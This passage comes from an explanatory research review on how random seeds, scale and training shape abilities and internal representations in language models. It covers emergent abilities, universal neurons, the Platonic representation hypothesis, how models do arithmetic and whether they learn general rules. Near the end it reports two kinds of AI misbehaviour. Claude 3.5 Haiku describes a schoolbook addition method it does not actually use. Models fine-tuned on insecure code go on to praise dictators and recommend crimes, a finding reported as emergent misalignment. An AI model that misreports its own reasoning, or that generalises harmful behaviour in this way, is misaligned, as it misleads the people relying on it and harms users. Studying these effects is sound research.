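The average score rises smoothly, but the developer sees a jump from 25 to 90, most likely at size 2, 3 or 4. In about 41 percent of cases, the score falls back to 25 at some larger size. The most common score at each size also jumps from 25 to 90 as q passes one half.

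Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in the addition results. The most common accuracy rose abruptly at a certain model size, while the average rose more gradually. They also found one seed whose scores jumped and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line. The seed number itself doesn't explain this difference, because the same number gives unrelated starting values in models of different sizes.

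The share of successful runs and their average accuracy also mostly rose gradually. The exception was the addition task, where they changed abruptly between two and three layers, as highly successful runs first appeared. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity the task requires. In the counting task, one-layer models were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on but never handled the longer sequences, however wide the models were. An ability can therefore require a minimum model size, but in a single series of runs it may not appear until the models are much larger.

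Averaging successful and failed runs together can also make larger models look worse. When the researchers widened the counting models without adding layers, average accuracy fell before it rose because fewer runs succeeded over part of the range, even though the successful runs kept improving. Wu and Lo explained a similar dip in language models by separating easy questions from hard ones. Testing whether chance contributes to such a dip would require separating the runs as well.

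Exact-match scoring could have created the two groups, so Zhao and colleagues also recorded the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged it over the test. One badly predicted token is enough to spoil this score, but the score has no cut-off that could turn gradual improvement into a jump. The runs still formed two groups, more clearly in addition than in counting.

### The same test on language models

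Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train a large language model from scratch 80 times, so they started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and its output step to new random values, then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They used 80 seeds for each mixture.

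When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the training text, most runs scored close to zero. At 10 percent, some runs stayed near zero and the others scored at least 25 percent, the level of guessing. Above 20 percent, all the runs scored around the guessing level or higher. A version with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level with fewer MMLU questions. The runs also split into two groups by loss, and a statistical test on the 10 percent mixture ruled out a distribution with a single peak.

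A score near zero is worse than guessing and happens when a model doesn't answer with one of the four letters. Chance therefore mainly affected whether a run relearned the test's format, which is different from knowing the answers. All 80 runs also inherited nearly everything from one original model, so the experiment could not detect the effects of chance on the original training.

The results on grammar are clearer. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could produce this question by moving the main verb's auxiliary, which is the rule of English, or by moving the first auxiliary in the sentence. Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The test used sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move",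 for which moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

With six layers, most of the 80 runs scored 100 percent on the test and some scored 0. With three layers, the runs clustered around 70 percent, which suggests that they applied neither rule consistently. The training text also contained statements for the model to copy, and some kinds of statement encouraged the English rule. Even when all the statements were of those kinds, some runs learned the other rule.

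### When an ability appears

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when abilities appear during training. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with checkpoints from ten seeds at each size.

Their main task was copying. The prompt contained a string and then repeated it without its last token, which the model had to supply. Three other tasks were to complete a word seen earlier in the prompt, continue a numbered list, and name the right person in a sentence about John and Mary. Each task consisted of one prompt. The researchers counted an ability as present if the right token was the model's most probable answer at the end of training. They then searched the checkpoints for the first one where this was true.

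Some of the smaller models never learned to copy. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs did, but this could still be partly luck, since a true success rate of 74 percent would produce the same result about one time in twenty. Models of the same size learned at very different times, but larger models learned earlier on average.

Differences in timing could explain why some runs appear to fail. Suppose an ability has the same small chance of appearing at every step, and the average wait is 100,000 steps. Pythia's training lasts 143,000 steps, so the share of runs that have the ability by the end is

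1 − e^(−143,000 ÷ 100,000) = 0.76

If the average wait is 300,000 steps, the share is only 0.38. Baherwani and colleagues argue that larger models succeed more often in Zhao and colleagues' experiments because they learn the necessary attention patterns faster. This explanation is plausible for copying but fits the grammar task less well. A model that has learned the wrong rule already answers every training question correctly, so switching to the right rule would not improve its accuracy on those questions.

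The probability of the right token stayed very low until the ability appeared, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so the jump was not caused by right-or-wrong scoring. The later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and the model trains on about 2 billion tokens between them, so the change may have been gradual even though it was fast compared with the whole of training.

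### Copying attention back in time

To find what had changed, the researchers compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one before it. They recorded each attention head's pattern, which is how much weight it puts on each earlier token, in the later checkpoint. They then ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt and replaced one head's pattern with the later version. The head still passed on its own vectors, so the replacement changed only the weight it put on each token. After testing every head, they kept the 16 whose new patterns most raised the probability of the right token.

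Replacing all 16 attention patterns at once closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. Replacing fewer had a smaller effect, so no single head was responsible. In the copying task, one head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token that should come next, as in the induction mechanism. The earlier checkpoint could evidently use the information once attention moved it to the right position.

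The researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on a prompt and then tested them on the same prompt, which makes a strong result more likely. Replacing the patterns of 16 random heads would show how much of the result is specific to the chosen heads. The experiment also goes back only one checkpoint, so it doesn't show how long the rest of the model had been ready.

Using a single prompt for each task is a more serious limitation. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several copying prompts, the same model learned them at different times. For the largest models, they also compared the top 16 heads for each pair of prompts. On average, the two prompts shared 6 of the 26 different heads on their lists, nearly five times the overlap expected by chance. In one run, they shared 2 of 30, hardly more than chance. The comparison covered only the seven of ten runs in which the model succeeded on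 every prompt. The perfect record of the 410-million-parameter models therefore applies to only one prompt, and copying in general may be less reliable.

### Why some patterns take so long to learn

In ordinary text, nobody knows which attention pattern is right, so Baherwani and colleagues designed two tasks with a known answer. In the first, the model reads 16 random bits and outputs 16 more. Each output bit depends on three input bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. For example, if an output depends on bits 2, 7 and 11, and these are 1, 0 and 1, the output is 0. The model has to learn which three bits matter for each output.

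The loss stayed flat for long periods and fell in a step each time the model learned one of the outputs. The order in which it learned them varied with the random seed. At one step the researchers examined, two attention heads settled on the right input bits at the same moment. When the researchers pushed the attention scores towards the right bits, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once, so the hard part was learning which bits to attend to.

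With 16 input bits, the hardest outputs to learn were those that depended on about half of the bits. The number of possible combinations is also largest there, with 12,870 ways to choose 8 bits from 16 but only 16 ways to choose one. With 32 bits, the models learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all of them.

The second task is a *cellular automaton*, a row of coloured cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The attention pattern is simple, but longer rows took much longer to learn. With 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers helped the models attend to the right cells, the models started to improve after about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

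Adding attention heads improved learning in both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern independently, so a model with more heads is more likely to find it early. This could explain why larger Pythia models learn earlier, but those models also differ in other ways. Greater size does not always help, since extra layers made the first task harder.

The researchers also tested whether training on artificial sequences first would make abilities appear sooner in language models with 160 million parameters. Word completion appeared earlier, but list continuation did not consistently appear earlier. They used only four seeds and warn that the variation between runs limits what they can conclude. Their Pythia models all have fewer than a billion parameters and they tested only elementary abilities, so the results may not apply to much larger models or more complex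 skills.

### Do different runs find the same solution?

Two runs with the same ability may still differ internally. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, distinguish four ways in which networks can be alike:

- *Functional*: they give the same outputs for the same inputs.
- *Algorithmic*: they compute those outputs by the same steps. Two networks that sort a list might use different sorting methods.
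- *Representational*: their activations contain the same information.
- *Implementation*: individual components do the same job, as when both networks have a neuron for French text.

They tested the last kind on GPT2 models trained on the same text with five different seeds. For every neuron in one model, they searched each of the other models for the neuron whose activations correlated most closely with it over 100 million tokens. To see how much correlation the search would find anyway, they repeated it with random mixtures of neurons. They called a neuron universal if its best real match had a correlation more than 0.5 higher, on average, than its best random match, so a neuron with correlations of 0.8 for real matches and 0.2 for random ones would qualify.

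Only 1.23 percent of neurons in GPT2-medium and 4.16 percent in GPT2-small were universal, meaning that they had close counterparts in other training runs. Most of these neurons have a clear meaning. One responds when the previous token contains a comma, another responds to medical text, and another makes years between 1700 and 2050 less likely as the next token. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed universal neurons through the training of five models. They appeared early and became more common, and more than 80 percent were still universal at later checkpoints. Disabling them increased the loss significantly, but Gurnee and colleagues had found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, so disabling them should do more damage than disabling average neurons anyway.

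The models may contain the same information despite the low percentages. If a feature is a direction across many neurons, two models can both represent it without any of their neurons matching. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks learned the same low-dimensional spaces but represented them along different axes. Researchers have to compare whole patterns of activation to detect this kind of similarity.

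### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. In this analogy, photographs and text are two kinds of shadow, and networks would recover the same world from either.

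Researchers can compare models by checking which inputs each one treats as similar. For example, they might start with 1,000 captioned photographs. For each photograph, they find the ten others whose vectors are closest to it in a vision model, then the ten captions closest to its caption in a language model. If, on average, three of those ten captions belong to photographs on the first list, the score is 0.3. Unrelated models would score about 10 ÷ 999, or 0.01.

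Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that were better at predicting text also had representations more like those of vision models. Huh and colleagues suggest that the more tasks a model must handle, the fewer representations will work for all of them. They acknowledge that convergence may be incomplete because different sources carry different information. Touch, for instance, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

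*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to convergence. Some measures compare the entire arrangement of the data, and their score for unrelated models rises roughly with d ÷ n, where d is the length of the vectors and n is the number of examples. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives 144 chances of a high score for two 12-layer models and 2,304 for two 48-layer models.

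Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the examples so that each photograph had the wrong caption, then measuring the score the same procedure produced. After this correction, the convergence in overall arrangement largely disappeared. Models still placed the same examples near each other, but the distances between them differed from model to model. The researchers call this weaker claim the Aristotelian hypothesis.

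Huh and colleagues base their main results on lists of nearest neighbours, which hold up after the correction. However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, rank standards of agreement in a hierarchy, with shared neighbours near the bottom, whereas a common representation would require agreement at the top. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises the possibility that the alignment partly reflects spurious correlations. Shuffling can rule out chance, but two models might still agree because both have learned something superficial that photographs and captions share.

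Some of the similarity may also come from the design of the networks. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random parameters had a CKA similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so training made the models less alike by this measure. But Gröger and colleagues found that the length of the vectors inflates some measures, including CKA, so the difference between the two figures is hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a similarity score also depends on the examples used to measure it.

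### Comparing J-spaces

Two models could organise their inputs in the same way but use the information differently. For this reason, Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared different models' J-lens vectors, which show how a change inside a model affects the words it produces. They used a version of CKA corrected so that unrelated models score about zero.

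Among 23 language models from five families, those from different families had an average similarity of 0.78 in their late layers. Much of this comes from the vocabulary, because the vectors that turn a model's final state into words had a similarity of 0.64 by themselves. Statistics about which words occur together in text explained little of it, since removing their effect lowered the similarity only from 0.78 to 0.72.

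If two J-spaces have the same shape, rotating one should make it fit the other. The researchers worked out a rotation from 6,000 words and used it to transfer the vectors of 300 other words between models. They then compared the side effects of adding a transferred vector with those of adding the receiving model's own. Steering a model towards "dog", for example, should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". In the late layers, the two sets of side effects had a correlation of 0.72, which was 92 percent of the correlation achieved by the best linear map.

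The vectors also worked in models that process images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from a language model, rotated it, and added it to one half of a picture of two dogs inside a vision-language model. The model then identified an elephant in that half. Across 24 pairs of objects and four language models, this succeeded 92 percent of the time. It worked less well in image classifiers that had never processed text, where a transferred vector had 23 percent of the effect of the classifier's own vector, and two-thirds of that effect also went to related classes.

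These models differ in design and training text as well as seed, so their similarity is unlikely to be luck. But the study compares model families rather than repeated runs, so it doesn't estimate how much the seed alone changes. A similar J-space also doesn't show that two models reach an answer by the same steps, because it records which words a direction promotes on average.

### Two ways to add on a clock

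Networks can learn different algorithms even for a very simple task. Zhong and colleagues (2023), cited by Gurnee and colleagues, found two for modular addition, the task used in the best-known research on grokking. Both algorithms represent each number as a point on a circle.

The method described earlier adds the two angles by multiplying cosines and sines, while the other method averages the two points. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 210 degrees. Doubling this gives 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The numbers 8 and 6 have the same sum, and their midpoint lies in the same direction.

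Averaging, unlike multiplication, works less well the further apart the two points are, because their midpoint is closer to the centre. For 9 and 3, the midpoint is exactly at the centre and has no direction. A network that averages therefore needs several circles with different rates of turning, so that no pair is opposite on all of them. Researchers can tell the two methods apart by checking whether a network's confidence depends on the difference between the two numbers.

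This is evidence against the idea that a task determines which algorithm a network learns, but it doesn't show how often runs that differ only in seed learn different algorithms. The grammar experiment does measure this for its own task, because the 80 runs in each group had the same design and training data. Their test scores showed which rule each run followed, but not which components implemented it.

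### Features that change with the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same language model with different seeds learn partly different features. Only the autoencoder's seed varied, so this result does not show that the language model's own features are a matter of chance.

An incomplete search alone could produce this result. Suppose a model has 1,000 features and each autoencoder finds 300 of them at random. Two autoencoders would then share about 90 features, or 30 percent of each list, even though every feature on both lists is real. This explanation is plausible because most autoencoders recovered less than a tenth of the known features in tests by Korznikov and colleagues. Autoencoders can also divide the same activations into features in different ways. Barez and colleagues list the instability among the failure modes of autoencoders.

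Anyone who uses autoencoders to compare two training runs should first train two autoencoders on a single run. Only differences larger than those between these two autoencoders can count as evidence that the runs differ.

### What recurs

The average loss varies little in comparison. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with language models, the distribution of training loss across 80 seeds had one smooth peak, while the MMLU results of such runs fell into separate groups. Two models can therefore predict text almost equally well even though only one has a particular ability. Some internal organisation also recurs across runs. Gurnee and colleagues found that matching neurons tend to be at similar depths in different models, and Baherwani and colleagues repeatedly found attention patterns suited to the task across runs.

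Chance most affects when a mechanism forms, which heads carry it out, and which rule a model learns when the training data fit more than one. Zhao and colleagues argue that to forecast an ability that depends on the seed, researchers need to predict both how likely a run is to succeed and how well a successful run will perform.

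## General rules or collections of heuristics

Models from two training runs can give the same answer to every training question and still follow different rules. A single model can also follow many rules at once. A model that adds correctly may apply one method to every pair of numbers, or it may combine partial rules that each cover some pairs. Philosophers and cognitive scientists argued about a similar question in the 1980s, when neural networks were tiny.

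### The argument from systematicity

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that neural networks, then often called connectionist models, cannot explain an obvious feature of thought. Their argument has four steps:

1. Thought is *systematic*. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. A system that manipulates symbols explains this. It builds both thoughts from the same parts ("John", "loves" and "Mary") by the same rule, so if it can build one, it can build the other.
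3. A network can represent the two thoughts by patterns with no parts in common. Training could give it one ability without the other, so it will have both only if its training happens to produce both.
4. An explanation has to show why minds are always systematic, and it isn't enough that they can be. Networks therefore don't explain systematicity, unless they are just a way of building a symbol system out of neurons.

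The claim about symbol systems is too strong. Someone could write a rule that allows only "John" before "loves", and the system would produce one sentence but not the other. Symbols guarantee systematicity only if the rules apply to every name, which is a further assumption. The claim about networks is correct but limited. A network that handles both sentences may have learned them separately, and its answers alone may not reveal this.

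### Structure without symbols

Paul Smolensky replied that a network can build thoughts out of reusable parts without containing symbols. Suppose that John is the vector (1, 0) and Mary is (0, 1). Adding the two gives (1, 1) for both sentences, so the information about who loves whom is lost. Smolensky's solution was to give each role a vector as well, for example (1, 1) for the lover and (1, −1) for the loved one. To bind a person to a role, the network multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. The result is a small grid called a *tensor product*, and a sentence is the sum of its grids:

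sentence = (person A ⊗ lover) + (person B ⊗ loved)

| | John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Second row | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |

If each number is the activation of a neuron, all four neurons are active in both sentences, and none of them represents John or the lover by itself. The network can still identify the lover by multiplying each row by the lover vector, adding up the results and halving them. This gives (1, 0), which is John, for the first sentence and (0, 1), which is Mary, for the second. The same operation works for any other person, including one who has never appeared as a lover.

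Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that nothing forces a network to represent sentences this way. Their objection matters if the aim is to explain why human thought is always systematic. Researchers can test whether a trained language model has reusable parts of this kind.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) shows that tensor products can describe what four popular interpretability methods measure, but leaves more complicated structures, such as the tree of phrases in a long sentence, to future work. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) tests how far models separate a word's part of speech and grammatical role from the rest of its representation. The test used 41,095 English sentences and models with between 125 million and 1.4 billion parameters, some trained on about as much language as a child might encounter. The paper concludes that word representations are both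 abstract and holistic. A pure tensor product could be separated completely into person and role, so this result only partly supports Smolensky.

### Training a network to be systematic

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2023), in *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network*, tried to train a network to generalise systematically. They trained a transformer on many small artificial languages. In each one, it received a few instructions with their meanings and had to interpret new ones. For example, if "dax" means a red circle, "wif" means a green circle and "dax fep" means three red circles, then "wif fep" should mean three green circles. The words changed meaning from one language to the next, so the network could not succeed by memorising them. It became about as systematic as people on the same kind of test, and it made some of the same mistakes.

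This shows that an ordinary network design can support systematic behaviour. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn can reply that the network became systematic only because the researchers designed its training to reward that. The network also failed on tests that required longer outputs than it had practised, although a fully general rule for "fep" would work for outputs of any length. Language models don't normally get this training, but predicting ordinary text also rewards recombining familiar words, so they may acquire some of the same ability.

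### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test case because the general rule is known. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two paths that work in parallel. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. If the estimate is right to within five, the answer must be 95, the only number between 87 and 97 that ends in 5.

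When asked how it had added the numbers, the model output a description of the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It could have learned this explanation from text about arithmetic, whatever method it uses.

The two paths are partly systematic. The last-digit path needs a table of only 100 pairs of digits, while a table of all sums of two numbers below 100 would need 10,000 entries. Schoolchildren use the same small table when they add in columns, but they also carry, and the model uses an estimate instead. Carrying works for numbers of any length. The estimate works less well for long numbers because it must be within about five of the answer, which is about 5 percent of 92 but only 0.05 percent of 9,200. Lindsey and colleagues also reported that the same addition circuitry sometimes operates in very different contexts, so the model doesn't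 need separate paths for every kind of sum.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, chiefly Llama3-8B, add, subtract, multiply and divide. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLPs in the second half of the model compute the answer. When the researchers kept these components and replaced the activations of all others with their averages, the model retained 96 percent of its performance, measured by the score of the correct answer.

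They then looked at single neurons in those MLPs. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for good performance. They plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers to find out what it does. For instance, one neuron is active for 226 − 68 because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern.

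Each neuron adds a little to the scores of several numbers, so no single neuron determines the answer. The number 158 gets the highest score because many of the active neurons add to it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a *bag of heuristics*.

Ablation supports the account. Disabling all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on problems that fitted the type's pattern by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent, and reduced it less on other problems. The researchers also disabled neurons chosen for each problem because the problem matched their patterns. This lowered accuracy far more than disabling the same number of heuristic neurons whose patterns did not match. The non-matching neurons are a stricter control than neurons drawn at random from the whole model, because they also matter for arithmetic.

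The model's mistakes were harder to explain. The researchers expected it to fail on problems that matched too few heuristics, but the problems it got wrong matched more on average than the ones it got right. The neurons' total support for the correct answer was slightly lower on the problems it got wrong.

The heuristics also seem to have been the main method from early in training. In Pythia-6.9B, Nikankin and colleagues found them at the earliest checkpoint that was good at arithmetic, and the final set formed gradually from there. They found no sign of a switch between methods like the one in small networks that learn modular addition. However, they defined the types of heuristic themselves after inspecting the neurons. The models they studied also treat a number such as 226 as one token, which makes it harder to learn a digit-by-digit method.

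### Numbers as positions on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly structure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They fitted the activation for each number a from 0 to 99 with nine quantities. One is a itself, and the others are its coordinates on four circles:

a, and cos(360° × a/T) and sin(360° × a/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

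T is the *period*, the number of steps that make a full turn. A line combined with a circle forms a helix, so the researchers call the whole structure a generalised helix. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on each circle, as small networks do in modular addition. For 36 + 59, the angles are as follows:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum | What the sum's angle means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
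| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |

The straight-line component can then rule out 195.

The researchers tested the fit by patching. They ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first number, then inserted the activation for the original number. The score of the original answer rose by up to 8.3 with the real activation and up to 7.2 with the nine-quantity helix reconstruction. It rose by up to 6.1 with the nine directions along which the activations vary most, and up to 3.1 with a nine-term polynomial. The helix captures most of what the model uses for addition. It did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation on three of five other tasks, including division by 5, so the model's representation of numbers probably has further structure.

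In GPT-J, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 appear to build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the central step in their account, the operation that combines the two angles, and they accept that models may use this method alongside others. The helix for the sum had less influence on the answer in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models.

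### Whether the three accounts conflict

The studies of heuristics and circles both analysed GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models cannot explain their different conclusions. Both also found that a small share of the neurons in the later MLPs does most of the work. But one neuron can fit both descriptions. Suppose that a neuron receives the input

cos(36° × (a + b − 5))

The input is 1 when the sum ends in 5, 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, 0.31 when it ends in 3 or 7, and negative otherwise. If the neuron is active only for positive inputs, it responds to sums that end in 3 to 7. Nikankin and colleagues could classify this neuron as a heuristic about the last digit, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as reading the circle with period 10. Claude's last-digit path could also use neurons like this. Claude's estimate of the sum's size corresponds roughly to the straight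 line and the circle with period 100.

The accounts differ on how the model combines its information. If it builds one representation of the sum and all the later neurons use it, the many patterns all come from that single result. In a true bag of heuristics, each neuron would work from the original numbers, and the results would be combined only in the final scores. Researchers could test this by changing the sum's angle on one circle and checking whether all the neurons that depend on the last digit change together.

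GPT-J solved 80.5 percent of the addition problems. This accuracy doesn't show whether it uses a general method or a collection of heuristics, because a general method that works with slightly inaccurate angles would also make mistakes.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also solves problems other than orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model that can predict orbits as well as Kepler did has also learned something like Newton's law.

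Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences from simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. When the researchers gave a simple algorithm the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

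The test was arguably unfair, because almost nothing about a light planet's mass can be inferred from its orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with masses drawn from the same range, and still obtained the wrong law. The variety of formulas is weaker evidence, because many strange formulas fit inaccurate predictions about equally well. Five formulas therefore need not mean that the model uses five laws. The comparison algorithm doesn't rule out this explanation, because its predictions were accurate.

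A similar test on Othello, a board game, gave a mixed result. A transformer trained on lists of moves proposed legal moves 99.9 percent of the time. The researchers assigned random labels to board positions, fine-tuned the model on 100 examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70, no better than a transformer with no Othello training (0.71). It tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. Yet the Othello training helped the model learn to identify which player had more pieces, raising its accuracy from 75 to 96 percent. The model had evidently learned a good deal about the board, even if it did not rely on the board when generalising from a few arbitrary examples.

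The paper includes a small test of OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas that matched them were again wrong. The test covered only five solar systems and models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about later models.

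### The reply from Kepler to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to how the orbit model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The tokens' vectors start out random, so the model initially has no information about which intervals are neighbours. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit fell into four blurred clusters. A model that represents distance this poorly would struggle to learn the law of gravitation, which depends on the square of distance.

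Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. Their transformer then learned to fit an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continue it. When they limited its attention to the most recent positions, it developed representations of force. The equation of motion shows why a short history is enough. For a short time step t,

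next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + t² × acceleration

A model given only the last two positions needs the force to predict the next one, because the acceleration depends on the force. With a long history of positions, a model can extend the ellipse without the force.

This is good evidence that transformers can learn such a law, but the researchers knew which law they wanted and chose the restriction to suit it. Their main data set was also simpler, with a single planet and a sun of constant mass.

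The experiment also shows a gap in the original argument, because a model can fail a test for one rule and still follow a different general rule. The model that fits ellipses uses one general method for every orbit, although that method isn't Newton's. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their test can only compare a model with a rule the researcher specifies in advance.

### The same picture from two networks

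*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Drawing each neuron's activation as a picture shows how the network builds up the skull.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. The second had the same design, but it started from random parameters and was trained in the usual way to copy the finished skull.

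In the bred network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Changing a single parameter can open the mouth or make the skull wink, and the picture usually remains a skull. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetric only in the output, and changing a parameter distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured*, because the network handles one concept in several unconnected places, and *entangled*, because changing one thing also changes others that should be independent.

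The two networks show that perfect output can hide very different internal structures, but they are weaker evidence about language models. The trained network had to reproduce only one picture, so using a separate method for each side was no disadvantage. A network that had to draw thousands of symmetric faces might do better with a shared method. The researchers raise this possibility, but say that more examples might also produce only more fragments. They point out that the bred network's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like skulls, so the order of learning may matter. Language models, by contrast, learn arithmetic and calculus at the same time.

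Their examples from language models are suggestive. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese in all three. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but failed when asked to replace chosen words in a sentence. The two tasks aren't quite equivalent, since changing "I" to "you" also pushes the model to change "am". There were also only three trials per prompt. A newer model that stops making such a mistake may have learned a shared method or may just cover more cases separately.

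*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives a reason to expect better structure in large models. Suppose a model has to keep track of five independent facts, each with ten possible values. Giving each of the 100,000 combinations its own direction would take far more dimensions than a model has, but representing the facts separately takes only 50 directions. The paper argues that the largest models are under extreme pressure to divide up their representations like this. This is a prediction about how those models store facts. A model could still use a collection of heuristics to add two numbers, even if it represented them in a perfectly orderly way.

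### How to tell a rule from a collection

Structured processing doesn't have to consist of one general rule. Column addition combines a table of digit sums with a procedure for carrying, and Claude's two paths combine a similar table with an estimate. The useful question is how much the different cases share, and several experiments can help to answer it:

| Experiment | If the cases share one method | If each case has its own |
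|---|---|---|
| Ask for the same sum about different objects | Accuracy stays about the same | Accuracy falls in unfamiliar settings |
| Disable a group of neurons | All kinds of problem suffer | Mainly the problems that fit one pattern suffer |
| Replace an intermediate result inside the model | Every later use of it changes | Only some uses change |
| Fine-tune on a few corrected examples | The correction spreads to all cases | It spreads only to similar ones |

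Testing in unfamiliar settings is the easiest of these methods, but it works only where the collection of heuristics has gaps. The trained skull network's output is right at every pixel, so it has no gaps, and only the experiments that change something inside a model could expose its structure.

Ablation results can also be misleading. In Llama3-8B, disabling one type of heuristic hurt performance most on the problems matching that heuristic. This is expected if the model uses a collection of heuristics, but it would also happen if the model built a single representation of the sum and different neurons then responded to different parts of it. Replacing that representation is a better test, similar to swapping one country for another in Claude's J-space. But a failed swap is ambiguous, because the model may keep separate copies of the information or the researchers may have changed the wrong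 direction.

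## Whether unexpected behaviour has a common internal cause

Unwanted behaviour can also come from one shared method or many separate ones. Fine-tuning a model on one subject sometimes changes how it responds to unrelated questions. The best-studied example is *emergent misalignment*, in which a model learns one narrow kind of harmful behaviour and then behaves harmfully in general. "Emergent" here refers to the behaviour spreading beyond the training examples, not to model size.

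### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned language models on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. When asked about other subjects, the models praised dictators and recommended crimes (Nadaf, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 2026). According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

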